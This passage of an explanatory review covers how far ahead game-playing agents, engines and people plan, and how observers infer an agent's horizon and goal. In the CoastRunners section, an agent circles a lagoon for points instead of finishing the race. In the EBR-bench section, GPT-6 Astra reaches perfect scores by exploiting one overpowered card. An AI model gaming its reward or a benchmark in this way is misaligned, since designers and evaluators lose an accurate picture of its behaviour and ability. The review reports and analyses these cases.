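max over a of V(s, a) − V(s, g) ≥ τ

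where V(s, a) is the program's value for move a in position s, g is the greedy move, and τ is a threshold set for each game. The measure is the share of these positions in which the player chooses a move with a higher value than g.

Suppose an Othello player has four moves, with values of 2, −1, −6 and −8, and the greedy move is the one worth −6. The best move is 8 better than the greedy one, which exceeds the Othello threshold of 5, so this is a trap. A player who chooses the move worth −1 avoids it, even though a better move was available. A player who picks at random also avoids it half the time. A high score therefore shows that a player has stopped following the greedy rule, but not necessarily that the player is planning. Guo and colleagues also report how much better the player's moves are than the greedy ones on average.

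Each of the study's 32 human participants played one of the games at least 11 times. Guo and colleagues put each player's games into groups of five, and the median player became less greedy within the first two groups, or about ten games, though the trend was noisier in CircleCat. All 12 Four in a Row players also came to choose the solver's best move more often, and 10 of the 11 Othello players got better in positions where the choice of move mattered most.

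This brought few wins. Between the first ten and last ten games, the median win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, but stayed at 0% in Othello and 20% in CircleCat.

Guo and colleagues then tested four self-improving agents, which store written lessons or other records of earlier games and use them in later ones. The agents sometimes became less greedy, but the improvement usually did not last, and most of them won none of their first ten or last ten games. Guo and colleagues do not say which language model the agents used, so it is unclear whether better models would have the same problem.

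The games examined closely suggest that greed was only one cause of the failures. In Four in a Row, one agent announced a winning move but had predicted the next board state incorrectly, so looking further ahead would not have helped.

In Othello, another agent wrote that it needed to analyse concrete sequences of moves instead of relying on general principles. It lost 24–12 after running out of legal moves and having to pass twice. In the next game, it wrote that it had to preserve its future moves, but it again had to pass and lost 25–11.

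The notes of one agent playing CircleCat already included advice to close off shared escape routes early. But the agent waited until the cat was one step from the edge with two exits open, then blocked one exit, and the cat escaped through the other. These agents could describe far-sighted play, but doing so did not reliably change their moves.

### Unfamiliar rules

An agent that does well in a familiar game may be recalling good strategies from its training data. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 20 text-based games with hidden and often strange rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents play each game five or ten times and can use what they learned in earlier attempts.

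In Haunted Inn, one of the games, an agent using Claude Opus 5 made a clearly greedy choice. The player has to give each guest a room that doesn't break any of the guest's taboos. Suppose one guest can safely sleep in room 1 or room 2, and a later guest only in room 1. Giving room 1 to the first guest works at first but leaves the later guest without a safe room. The agent made this kind of mistake even though it had stated the relevant taboos correctly. In its next attempt, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest safe options.

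This example shows that an agent can know the rules and still choose greedily, and that it can correct the mistake after one failure. A single example doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

Agents can also be greedy in a different sense, by repeating whatever has worked best so far instead of trying something that might work better. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested language models on simple choice tasks and noughts and crosses. The models settled too early on options that had done well, and often described a good strategy without following it. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more and narrowed the gap between what they wrote and what they did.

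Even an agent with a very long planning horizon will fail to explore, and so miss a better strategy, if it wrongly believes that none exists. In a Learn2Play game about combining ingredients to make gems, one Opus 5 agent gave up on making more valuable gems after several failed attempts and kept repeating the recipes it knew.

Li and colleagues found some evidence that people explore more than agents. In games that didn't change between attempts, an agent's consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the three best human players of each game. After a worse attempt, these players set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

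The scores don't show that humans do better in general. Each person or agent has a peak score, which is their best result, and an average score over all their attempts.

| Player | Peak score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
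| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The human row uses the person with the highest peak score among the 21 to 30 who played each game, which is a demanding standard. Several agents still had higher average scores. Opus 5.5 also beat the best human in a game that requires combining clues and then carrying out a long series of steps to rescue passengers.

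Claude Code and OpenCode are agent harnesses, software that calls a model in a loop and gives it tools. Changing only the harness raised Opus 5's peak score by 7.3 points, so an agent's apparent foresight depends partly on its harness. In OpenCode, for example, the model can review earlier feedback, run calculations or check a plan before it acts, whereas the self-improving methods that Li and colleagues tested follow fixed steps.

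### Newer models in longer games

In the video game Slay the Spire, the player fights a series of enemies with a deck of cards and adds cards along the way. Added cards stay in the deck for later fights, so the card that helps most in the next fight may be a poor choice for the whole game.

*How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that the best models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest on SpireClimb, a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to win at all, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

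An agent that considered only the next fight would have difficulty winning this often, but the win rate doesn't show how the agent chose its cards. Players have written a great deal about Slay the Spire, so a model could follow general advice about which cards work well together without working out the consequences itself. That advice would act like a learned value function. The much lower win rate at the hardest setting could come from weaker planning or from having less room for error.

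Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests learning with a more obscure game, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Models play it repeatedly and take notes that they can use in later attempts. The results changed quickly during 2026, according to the reports listed in Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*. On July 1, Epoch AI reported that models did not get better with practice. By October 7, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, but it did this by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned.

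Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three later models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, were the first to improve substantially over ten attempts. The unsteady learning that Guo and colleagues observed may therefore not be a lasting limit of language-model agents, though the games and agents were different.

Improvement with practice is still not a direct measure of foresight. Epoch AI uses the game as a proxy for learning unfamiliar work on the job. An agent could improve by noting where useful things are or which cards are strong, while still planning only a few steps ahead. GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores show that one very strong move can take the place of a long plan.

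### What a "time horizon" measures

The research nonprofit METR publishes a widely quoted measure called the time horizon, which is easy to confuse with a planning horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model takes or how far ahead it looks.

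The time a task takes doesn't determine how much lookahead it needs. A programmer might spend a day fixing 100 separate errors, each of which the computer reports as soon as the previous one is gone. An agent could finish this job by always fixing the next error. A strong chess player may find a forced checkmate in five moves within a few minutes, but proving that it works means looking nine plies ahead.

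A model's time horizon can also grow because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a task has n steps, and the agent completes each one with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the task is pⁿ, which falls with n just as a discounted reward's weight falls with delay, so the half-life formula applies with p in place of γ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance at about 693. The second agent's time horizon would be ten times as long, even if it never considered anything beyond the next step.

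In a real task such as a large software project, a poor design choice on the first day can cause failures weeks later, and an agent that can't foresee them may have to start again. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence of far-sighted choice when the tasks include early decisions like this, but the number alone isn't enough to tell whether they do.

The measure also becomes less precise for stronger models. Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that newly released models may go unmeasured for some time.

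*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's newest results and described these abilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at work that depends on judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

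This weakness could come from poor foresight, because a test's flaws may appear only when someone runs it and interprets the results. It could equally come from not knowing what makes a test useful. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator could tell the model what each design would lead to and see whether its choices improve.

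## What do a game engine's choices reveal about its objective?

A game engine's designers choose its objective, so anyone can check whether the engine's behaviour matches it. In several well-known cases, moves that seemed careless, patient or greedy had a different explanation.

### Winning by half a point

In May 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. In *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (VentureBeat, 2017), DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis explains that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it takes the path it rates as most certain.

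Suppose a program can choose between a safe move with a 99% chance of winning by half a point and an ambitious move with a 95% chance of winning by 20 points. For simplicity, assume each move loses by the same margin if it fails.

| Objective | Safe move | Ambitious move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only (win = 1, loss = −1) | 0.98 | 0.90 | safe |
| Expected margin in points | 0.49 | 18 | ambitious |
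| KataGo's mixture of result and score | 0.99 | 1.09 | ambitious |

KataGo, the Go program whose blind spot came up earlier, adds a term for the score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the value of a game that ends with a margin of x points as

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan( (x − x₀)/b )

The first part is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, b is the width of the board and c sets how much the score counts. The table uses b = 19, x₀ = 0 and c = 0.4, the setting for most of KataGo's main training run.

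The arctangent flattens for large margins, which limits how much risk KataGo will take for extra points. It would choose the ambitious move only if that move's chance of winning were above about 91%. A program that maximised the expected margin would choose it at any chance above about 51%.

At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the margin it currently expects. If x₀ stayed at zero, a program 60 points ahead would gain about one-eleventh as much from an extra point as it would in a level game. Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

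### Caution or indifference

A program may win by half a point because it gave up points to make the win safer, as in the example. It may also do so because several moves were equally likely to win and it had no reason to pick the one that earned more points.

An experiment in *SAI*, by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, helps to separate the two. Their program, also called SAI, plays Go on a 9×9 board, and its network estimates the chance of winning for any number of bonus points. The search can therefore aim for a bigger win by evaluating positions as if SAI had fewer points than it does, which changes the objective without retraining the network. The table gives results for SAI playing White, averaged over three networks. SAI aimed for extra points only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50%.

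| How strongly SAI aimed for points | Wins against an equal opponent | Average winning margin | Wins against a weaker opponent | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| Slightly | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| Moderately | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| Strongly | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

SAI won fewer games against an equal opponent as soon as it aimed for more points, but against the weaker opponent it could gain the first ten extra points with no measurable loss of wins. It had been passing up those ten points because they did not make its win any safer.

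A program that is indifferent to points can also be very strong. Morandin and colleagues compared SAI with Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero that learns only from wins and losses. Two strong amateurs judged 20 of each program's wins against the same weak opponent, without knowing which program had played. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. Yet Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games against SAI.

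A program that ignores margins also gains nothing by keeping a defeat small. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's play collapsed in its fourth game against Lee Sedol, once it could no longer find a clear way to win. It made threats that Lee could easily refute, and lost points by doing so. AlphaGo's objective treats a 20-point loss the same as a one-point loss, so it may have been risking points on the chance that Lee would make a mistake. The horizon effect can produce similar moves, so the moves alone don't show whether the objective or the horizon effect was responsible.

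### Training on the score

In Go, perfect play would remove the conflict between winning and maximising the margin, because a player who can guarantee the largest possible margin wins whenever a win is possible. The two objectives conflict only when a program is uncertain how the game will go and has to average over good and bad outcomes.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a version of Leela Zero to maximise its final score on a 9×9 board. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. It seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result, and in balanced positions it often overreached when it could have won narrowly.

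The program's only reward was the score at the end of the game, even though its play looks like short-sighted greed. It was also rated about 1,500 Elo points below a similar program trained on wins and losses, so some of the bad moves may reflect poor learning. Pasqualini and colleagues report a single training run, which stopped improving early.

*On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two versions of a Monte Carlo tree search program, each with 400 simulations, in Carcassonne, a board game in which players score points by laying tiles. The version rewarded for the difference in scores beat the one rewarded for winning in 45 of 50 games when it moved first and 48 of 50 when it moved second. With so few simulations, the score probably gave the search more information about each move than a win or loss alone. An engine that collects points may therefore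 be doing so to win.

### Wandering in a won position

Like Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, an engine that scores positions only as wins, draws or losses can have trouble finishing a game it is winning. UC Irvine's *Strategy and board game programming* (1999) gives a chess position in which White can checkmate at once with the queen. White can also move the king away and back, and if Black's king does the same, the position repeats. White still has a forced win after each of these king moves, so a search that gives all wins the same value does not rank the checkmate above them.

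The engine may already have found the checkmate, so searching deeper doesn't help until the search reaches a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule. That draw gives the engine a reason to choose a different move.

A test that counts only moves that give up a win can miss this behaviour. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero on chess endings with three or four pieces, where the correct result of every position is known. With a strong network and 400 simulations per move, Leela made no mistakes in any of the three-piece endings. But any move that kept the win counted as correct, even if it delayed the win. Haque and colleagues leave open how often such moves would lead to a draw under the fifty-move rule.

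### Making the engine finish

The usual remedy in alpha-beta programs is to subtract the number of plies from the score for a win. If a win is worth 1,000, checkmate on the first ply scores 999 and on the third scores 997. The rule is reversed for losses, so a losing engine delays defeat as long as it can. According to UC Irvine's notes, Othello does not need this correction, because every move fills a square and the game has to end.

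| How the engine scores a certain win | Win in 5 moves | Win in 50 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 minus the number of plies | 991 | 901 |
| Discounting at γ = 0.99 per move | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Discounting at γ = 0.9999 per move | 0.9995 | 0.995 |

Mate-distance scores help only when the search reaches checkmate. They are well above the score of any position without a forced win, so the engine never gives up a certain win for a quicker but uncertain one.

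Discounting can lead an engine to trade certainty for speed. If a draw is worth 0 and γ = 0.99, an engine would prefer a 64% chance of winning in five moves, with a draw otherwise, to a certain win in 50. At γ = 0.9999, it would prefer the quick win only if the chance of success were above about 99.6%. A small discount is therefore enough to break ties between equally likely wins without encouraging reckless play.

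Endgame tables solve the problem for positions with up to seven pieces by storing the result of perfect play and a count of moves. Some tables count the moves to checkmate. The widely used Syzygy tables count the moves to the next winning capture, pawn move or checkmate, as Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* explains. A capture or pawn move restarts the fifty-move count, so this method keeps the win from becoming a draw under the fifty-move rule but does not always find the fastest win.

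The two counts can recommend different moves in the same position. A Lichess user gives an example in *Endgame Table base prioritizing 50 move rule reset over quickest checkmate variation*. Stockfish suggested a king move as the fastest route to checkmate, while the table suggested a pawn move that gave check and restarted the fifty-move count. The pawn move was the best by the table's measure, though it could look like a grab for quick progress. According to its documentation, *Syzygy tablebases*, Stockfish uses the table to rule out moves that would throw away the win, then searches the remaining moves for the shortest checkmate.

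Leela's developers added a network output that predicts how many moves are left in the game. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists shorter wins and less "shuffling" among its intended benefits. By default, the adjustment for game length is at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1 and applies only when the position's value is above 0.80 or below −0.80, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*.

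In the earlier example, the safe and ambitious moves had values of 0.98 and 0.90. Suppose the ambitious move led to a much quicker win. Even if it got the full bonus and the safe move got the full penalty, the adjustment would total 0.06, less than the gap of 0.08, so Leela would still choose the safe move. A user's post on an engine forum, *The new MLH settings*, recommends a limit of 0.15, which could reverse the choice.

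### Sacrifices without patience

AlphaZero became famous for giving up pieces to gain advantages that took many moves to appear. VentureBeat described it as willing to sacrifice pieces "in the pursuit of long-term goals". AlphaZero's only reward was the result of the game, so giving up a piece did not in itself reduce its reward. A human player who made the same sacrifice would, by contrast, seem patient, because they would be accepting a loss now for a gain later.

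Suppose a sacrifice gives up three pawns' worth of material and raises the chance of winning from 60% to 70%. An engine rewarded only for winning prefers the sacrifice at any discount factor γ above 0, as long as the game lasts equally long either way. Now suppose a second engine is rewarded for material, and the sacrifice wins back nine pawns' worth ten moves later. This engine compares a loss of 3 now with a gain of 9γ¹⁰, so it makes the sacrifice only if γ is above about 0.90. The sacrifice therefore requires a high γ only in the engine rewarded for material.

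AlphaZero learned that material helps to win games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) finds that AlphaZero's network learned most of this between steps 10,000 and 30,000 of a million-step training run. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimates the value of each type of piece by predicting the results of AlphaZero's games from the difference in how many of each type the two players have.

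| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |

The values are in pawns, and those for ordinary chess are close to the ones chess players use. When the rules about winning changed, the estimated values changed too, most of all for the rook. One would expect this if material matters to AlphaZero only as a means of winning.

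An observer who assumes that an engine like AlphaZero aims to win material will misread its choices. In a position from *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), AlphaZero advanced a pawn to gain space instead of recapturing material. A grandmaster had rejected the move because Black could reply with a rook move and try to keep the extra material.

AlphaGo made similar choices in Go. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes exchanges that "pay a definite price for uncertain profit". In these exchanges AlphaGo gave up territory and position, which had value under its objective only as a means of winning.

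Nor does a sacrifice show that the engine searched deeply, since Ruoss and colleagues' program often sacrificed pieces without searching at all.

### Circling for points

Most players of the video game CoastRunners would take the goal to be finishing a boat race quickly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

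A far-sighted agent could also circle the lagoon, even though doing so looks like chasing the nearest points. Suppose, as an invented example, that following the course earns 1 point per step for 100 steps, after which the race ends. Reaching the lagoon takes 20 steps without points, but circling there then earns 0.6 points per step for 200 steps. Circling therefore earns 120 points in total, compared with 100 for following the course.

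| γ | Return from the course | Return from the lagoon | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 | finish the race |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 42.5 | finish the race |
| 0.999 | 95.2 | 106.7 | circle |
| 1 | 100 | 120 | circle |

Here the short-sighted agent finishes the race, and the far-sighted one gives up early points to circle for longer. Making the agent more far-sighted moves it further from what its designers wanted. OpenAI did not report how the real agent behaved at other discount factors, so the example shows only that circling is compatible with far-sightedness.

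Designers often use a score because the final result is hard to learn from. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent rewarded only for winning learned poorly against a strong built-in opponent. When rewarded for the game's own score instead, the agent could ignore a chance to attack the enemy base while trying to raise that score, and so miss its best opportunity to win.

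### Changing one thing at a time

A designer with access to the engine can directly explain a strange choice by changing the reward, discount factor, search depth and leaf evaluation one at a time. The table shows these changes for the invented boat race. The original planner uses γ = 1 and searches all 220 steps.

| Change | Course | Lagoon | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 120 | circle |
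| Reward only finishing, with 100 points | 100 | 0 | finish |
| Lower γ to 0.99 | 63.4 | 42.5 | finish |
| Search 100 steps, no leaf evaluation | 100 | 48 | finish |
| Search 100 steps, correct leaf evaluation | 100 | 120 | circle |

Three different changes make the boat finish, so seeing it finish after one of them doesn't by itself identify the fault. Changing the task can help. If the lagoon is next to the start and gives 1.2 points per step, the planners with a lower γ or a shorter search circle too, because the lagoon gives more points from the first step. The planner rewarded only for finishing still completes the race.

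Testing one change at a time can also miss a combination of faults. In the 4-or-10 example, a planner with γ = 0.5, a search depth of two and no leaf evaluation goes left. Raising γ to 0.9 alone doesn't change this, because the 10 is still beyond the search depth. Searching four moves deep alone doesn't change it either, because the 10 is discounted to 1.25. The planner goes right only when both changes are made. If no single change has an effect, the designer should try pairs.

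Learned leaf values make it harder to change the objective alone. If a designer changes the reward or γ in the search, the network's values still reflect the old objective. Retraining the network fixes this but may also make it stronger or weaker, as in Pasqualini and colleagues' experiment.

Some engines avoid the problem by estimating each possible outcome separately. Leela Chess Zero's network, for example, can predict the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the engine's settings let the user change the value of a draw. Suppose White can take a certain draw or gamble on a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the gamble is worth −0.2, so White takes the draw. If a draw counts as a loss for White, the gamble is the better choice. White's play becomes much riskier, although its horizon and predictions are the same.

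Haque and colleagues' endgame tests show how to vary search and network quality separately. The table gives Leela's error rate over 4.7 million positions where each side has a king and a pawn.

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10.0% | 0.88% |
| Strong | 0.44% | 0.009% |

Either change alone removes most of the errors, and the two together remove nearly all of them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the leaf evaluation, because the stronger network also improves the choice of moves to search.

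One position that Haque and colleagues examined closely had two winning king moves and a third that only drew. Leela's network valued the drawing move at 0.91 and the better-rated winning move at 0.85. Leela still chose the drawing move after 1,600 simulations, and switched to a winning move only after about 12,000. Its objective was the same throughout, so the first choice came from a bad evaluation that the shorter search had not corrected. An observer who saw only that choice might have concluded that Leela's objective did not favour a win over a draw.

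## Can an observer recover a planner's horizon and goal from its behaviour?

A planner's engineers can change its reward, discount factor and search depth one at a time, but an outside observer may see only its choices. If the planner takes the 4 in the 4-or-10 example, it may discount the future heavily, search too few moves ahead, or place little value on the distant outcome. Without further assumptions, the observer can't tell which, however many choices the planner makes.

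### Different goals behind the same choices

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 might get nothing on the right path until the reward of 10. The position before the last move is then worth 10, the two before it, going back from there, are worth 5 and 2.5, and the whole path is worth 1.25, so the agent goes left. Three other agents have the same values for these positions.

| γ | Rewards on the four moves of the right path | Value of the right path |
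|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | −1, −2, −4, 10 | 1.25 |
| 1 | −1.25, −2.5, −5, 10 | 1.25 |

The agent with γ = 0 is completely myopic but gets a reward for every step towards the end, while the agent with γ = 0.9 is far-sighted but is penalised for travelling. All four agents would accept and refuse the same rewards for stopping, wherever on the path an observer placed them.

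The same construction works in any environment. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's value for action a in state s, and V(s) the value of its best action there. For any other discount factor γ′, define a new reward:

R′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ′ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An agent with this reward and γ′ adds back the discounted future value and gets Q(s, a) again, so it makes the same choice in every state. A myopic agent can imitate a shallow search in the same way. A planner with γ = 1, a search depth of two and no leaf evaluation values the four positions on the right path at 0, 0, 10 and 10. A myopic agent with those numbers as its rewards behaves identically.

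### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Economists have the same problem when they estimate how much people care about the future. In the standard model, a person's choice depends on the value of each option plus some random variation. If the researcher puts no restrictions on what people want, any discount factor from 0 up to (but not including) 1 can fit the observed choices. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace this general result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Many researchers therefore assume a value such as 0.95.

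To do better, a researcher needs something that changes the future consequences of a choice but not its immediate payoff. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) calls this an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord give an example from American drug insurance, where patients paid 25% of their costs until their total annual spending reached $2,510, and then paid the full price. A myopic patient would cut back only after reaching that limit. A far-sighted patient who was close to the limit late in the year would cut back before reaching it, even though the price of the next prescription had not changed.

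An experimenter can run similar tests on an artificial agent. In the table below, the experimenter moves the distant prize closer or makes it larger. Intermediate moves give no reward, and the reward on the left is always 4.

| Agent | 10 on the fourth move | 10 on the second move | 100 on the fourth move |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, searches four moves | left | right | right |
| γ = 1, searches two moves, no leaf evaluation | left | right | left |
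| γ = 1, searches four moves, values the prize at 1% of its stated size | left | left | left |

Three tests separate the three explanations here. An agent with γ = 0.3 would also go left every time, but a prize of 100 on the second move would distinguish it from the agent that hardly values the prize. All these inferences require the observer to know that the intermediate moves are worth nothing and that a prize ten times as large is worth ten times as much to the agent.

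Even with a valid exclusion restriction, more than one discount factor may fit the data. Abbring and Daljord construct a case with three states and two choices in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95, with effective horizons of about 1.5 and 20 steps, fit the same data. This can happen because the discount factor also affects how much is at stake in the future. A person who cares little about a large future difference can make the same choices as one who cares a lot about a small one.

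In some simpler problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, an observer can recover a unique answer. Using several exclusion restrictions can also narrow the possibilities, because the true discount factor must satisfy all of them. Present-biased discounting, which gives extra weight to the present, has two unknown parameters, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that identifying them requires at least two restrictions.

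These methods also assume that people predict the future correctly and maximise their discounted utility. If someone ignores a distant consequence because they never thought of it, these methods may estimate a low discount factor.

### Reward shaping and the wrong discount factor

Designers sometimes change a reward on purpose while keeping the best policy the same. In potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The designer then adds

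γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Arriving in a state adds γ times its potential, and leaving it one step later subtracts the potential, which discounting reduces by the same factor. The additions cancel along any path, apart from the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. (The end of the task must have a potential of 0.)

For the 4-or-10 example at γ = 0.9, let the potential be 0 at the fork and 8.1, 9 and 10 at the next three positions on the right path. The rewards on that path change from 0, 0, 0, 10 to 7.29, 0, 0, 0. An agent with γ = 0.9 goes right in both cases. With the new rewards, a completely myopic agent also goes right, because the first move now gives a reward of 7.29. An observer who sees an agent go right therefore can't tell whether the agent looked ahead or its designer built the distant consequences into the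 reward.

Shaping terms cancel only if the agent's discount factor, γ, matches the one in the shaping formula. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour and usually assumes a value for γ. Suppose the assumed value is 0.91 and the inferred reward includes shaping terms that give some irrelevant state a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.91, these terms have no effect on behaviour. But for an agent trained on this reward with γ = 0.90, arriving in the state adds 910, and leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000, which is discounted to 900. Each visit therefore adds a net 10, so the agent may seek out a state that the original agent had no reason to visit.

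Skalse and Abate proved a general form of this result. For standard models of behaviour, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong in any environment where actions affect what happens next. This is a worst case, and a method biased towards simple rewards would be unlikely to include a potential of 1,000, although the data alone would not rule it out.

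### Short-sighted agents can be easier to read

A short-sighted agent can reveal more about its goal than a far-sighted one, if the observer knows it is short-sighted. Suppose the observer wants to know whether the left path in the 4-or-10 example is worth 1 or 4 to the agent. At γ = 0.99, the right path is worth 9.70, so the agent goes right in both cases and the observer can't tell them apart. At γ = 0.5, the right path is worth 1.25, so the agent goes right if the left path is worth 1 and left if it is worth 4.

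*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this idea with simulated people who had various biases, including several kinds of short-sightedness. In 20 small random environments, a program tried to infer which of 64 possible reward functions a simulated person had. When the program knew the type and strength of the bias, nearly every type had at least one strength at which the reward was easier to infer than from perfectly rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver behaved the same way whether they preferred high or low speed, while a short-sighted driver who liked speed started to overtake on the right.

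The advantage can disappear if the observer has the wrong model. An observer who assumed γ = 0.99 and saw the agent go left would conclude that the left path was worth more than 9.70. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as rational apart from random mistakes could give worse results than ignoring the behaviour. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength still helped. The people were simulated, so the experiment shows what is possible with a correct model but not how easily a researcher could find one for real people.

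### Estimating how many moves people plan

Board games reduce the ambiguity because researchers can assume that players want to win. They can then build a program that searches like a person and adjust its settings until its moves resemble a particular player's.

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, fitted a planning program to the moves of 40 people playing a version of four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board. The program scores positions by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and extends the most promising line of play. It drops moves that look bad and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as a person might. It correctly predicted 41% of the moves they had held back from the fitting.

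Van Opheusden and colleagues defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the program's search. Most players' choices fitted a depth of four to six moves. In a separate experiment, 30 people practised over five sessions. Their fitted depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points in total. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns.

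Other evidence suggests that fitted depth reflects how players actually plan. It rose when players had more time per move, and the squares that the program examined partly matched where players looked. The exact number of moves is less certain. The program stops searching at a random point, so it often continues after its choice has settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop once further search was unlikely to change its decision, the estimated depth fell. An observer can't tell from choices alone where this stopping point should be, although estimated depth still increased with practice across a range of settings.

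Recognising familiar patterns can look like searching ahead, as it can in the chess networks described earlier. The model distinguishes search depth from the use of patterns it includes, but van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that players may use patterns it lacks.

People seem to plan much less in an unfamiliar game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people made 9,892 moves in games that were mostly new to them. A model that looks one step ahead predicted these moves better than one that searches about five steps, and it was the best fit in 37 of 41 games. The deeper model also evaluated positions differently, so this comparison does not isolate depth. The estimated depth may also depend on the task. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* used puzzles that required planning one to eight steps ahead,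 and the depth that best fitted people's first attempts matched the minimum each puzzle required. A low estimate from easy puzzles therefore doesn't show that someone can't plan further.

### When a partner hides the horizon

Estimating a horizon is harder when players' goals differ. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) studies a ten-round game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and gives some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the gift, and the trustee decides how much to return.

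Hula and colleagues modelled the investor and the trustee each with a planning horizon of 0, 2 or 7 rounds, a level of guilt about getting more than the other player, and a level of reasoning about the other player's thoughts. They fixed the discount factor at 1, so the model cannot represent impatience separately from the planning horizon. A far-sighted trustee can return more than a fair share in early rounds to encourage larger investments, then keep more later. Simulated trustees with a horizon of 2 exploited the investor too early and built less trust.

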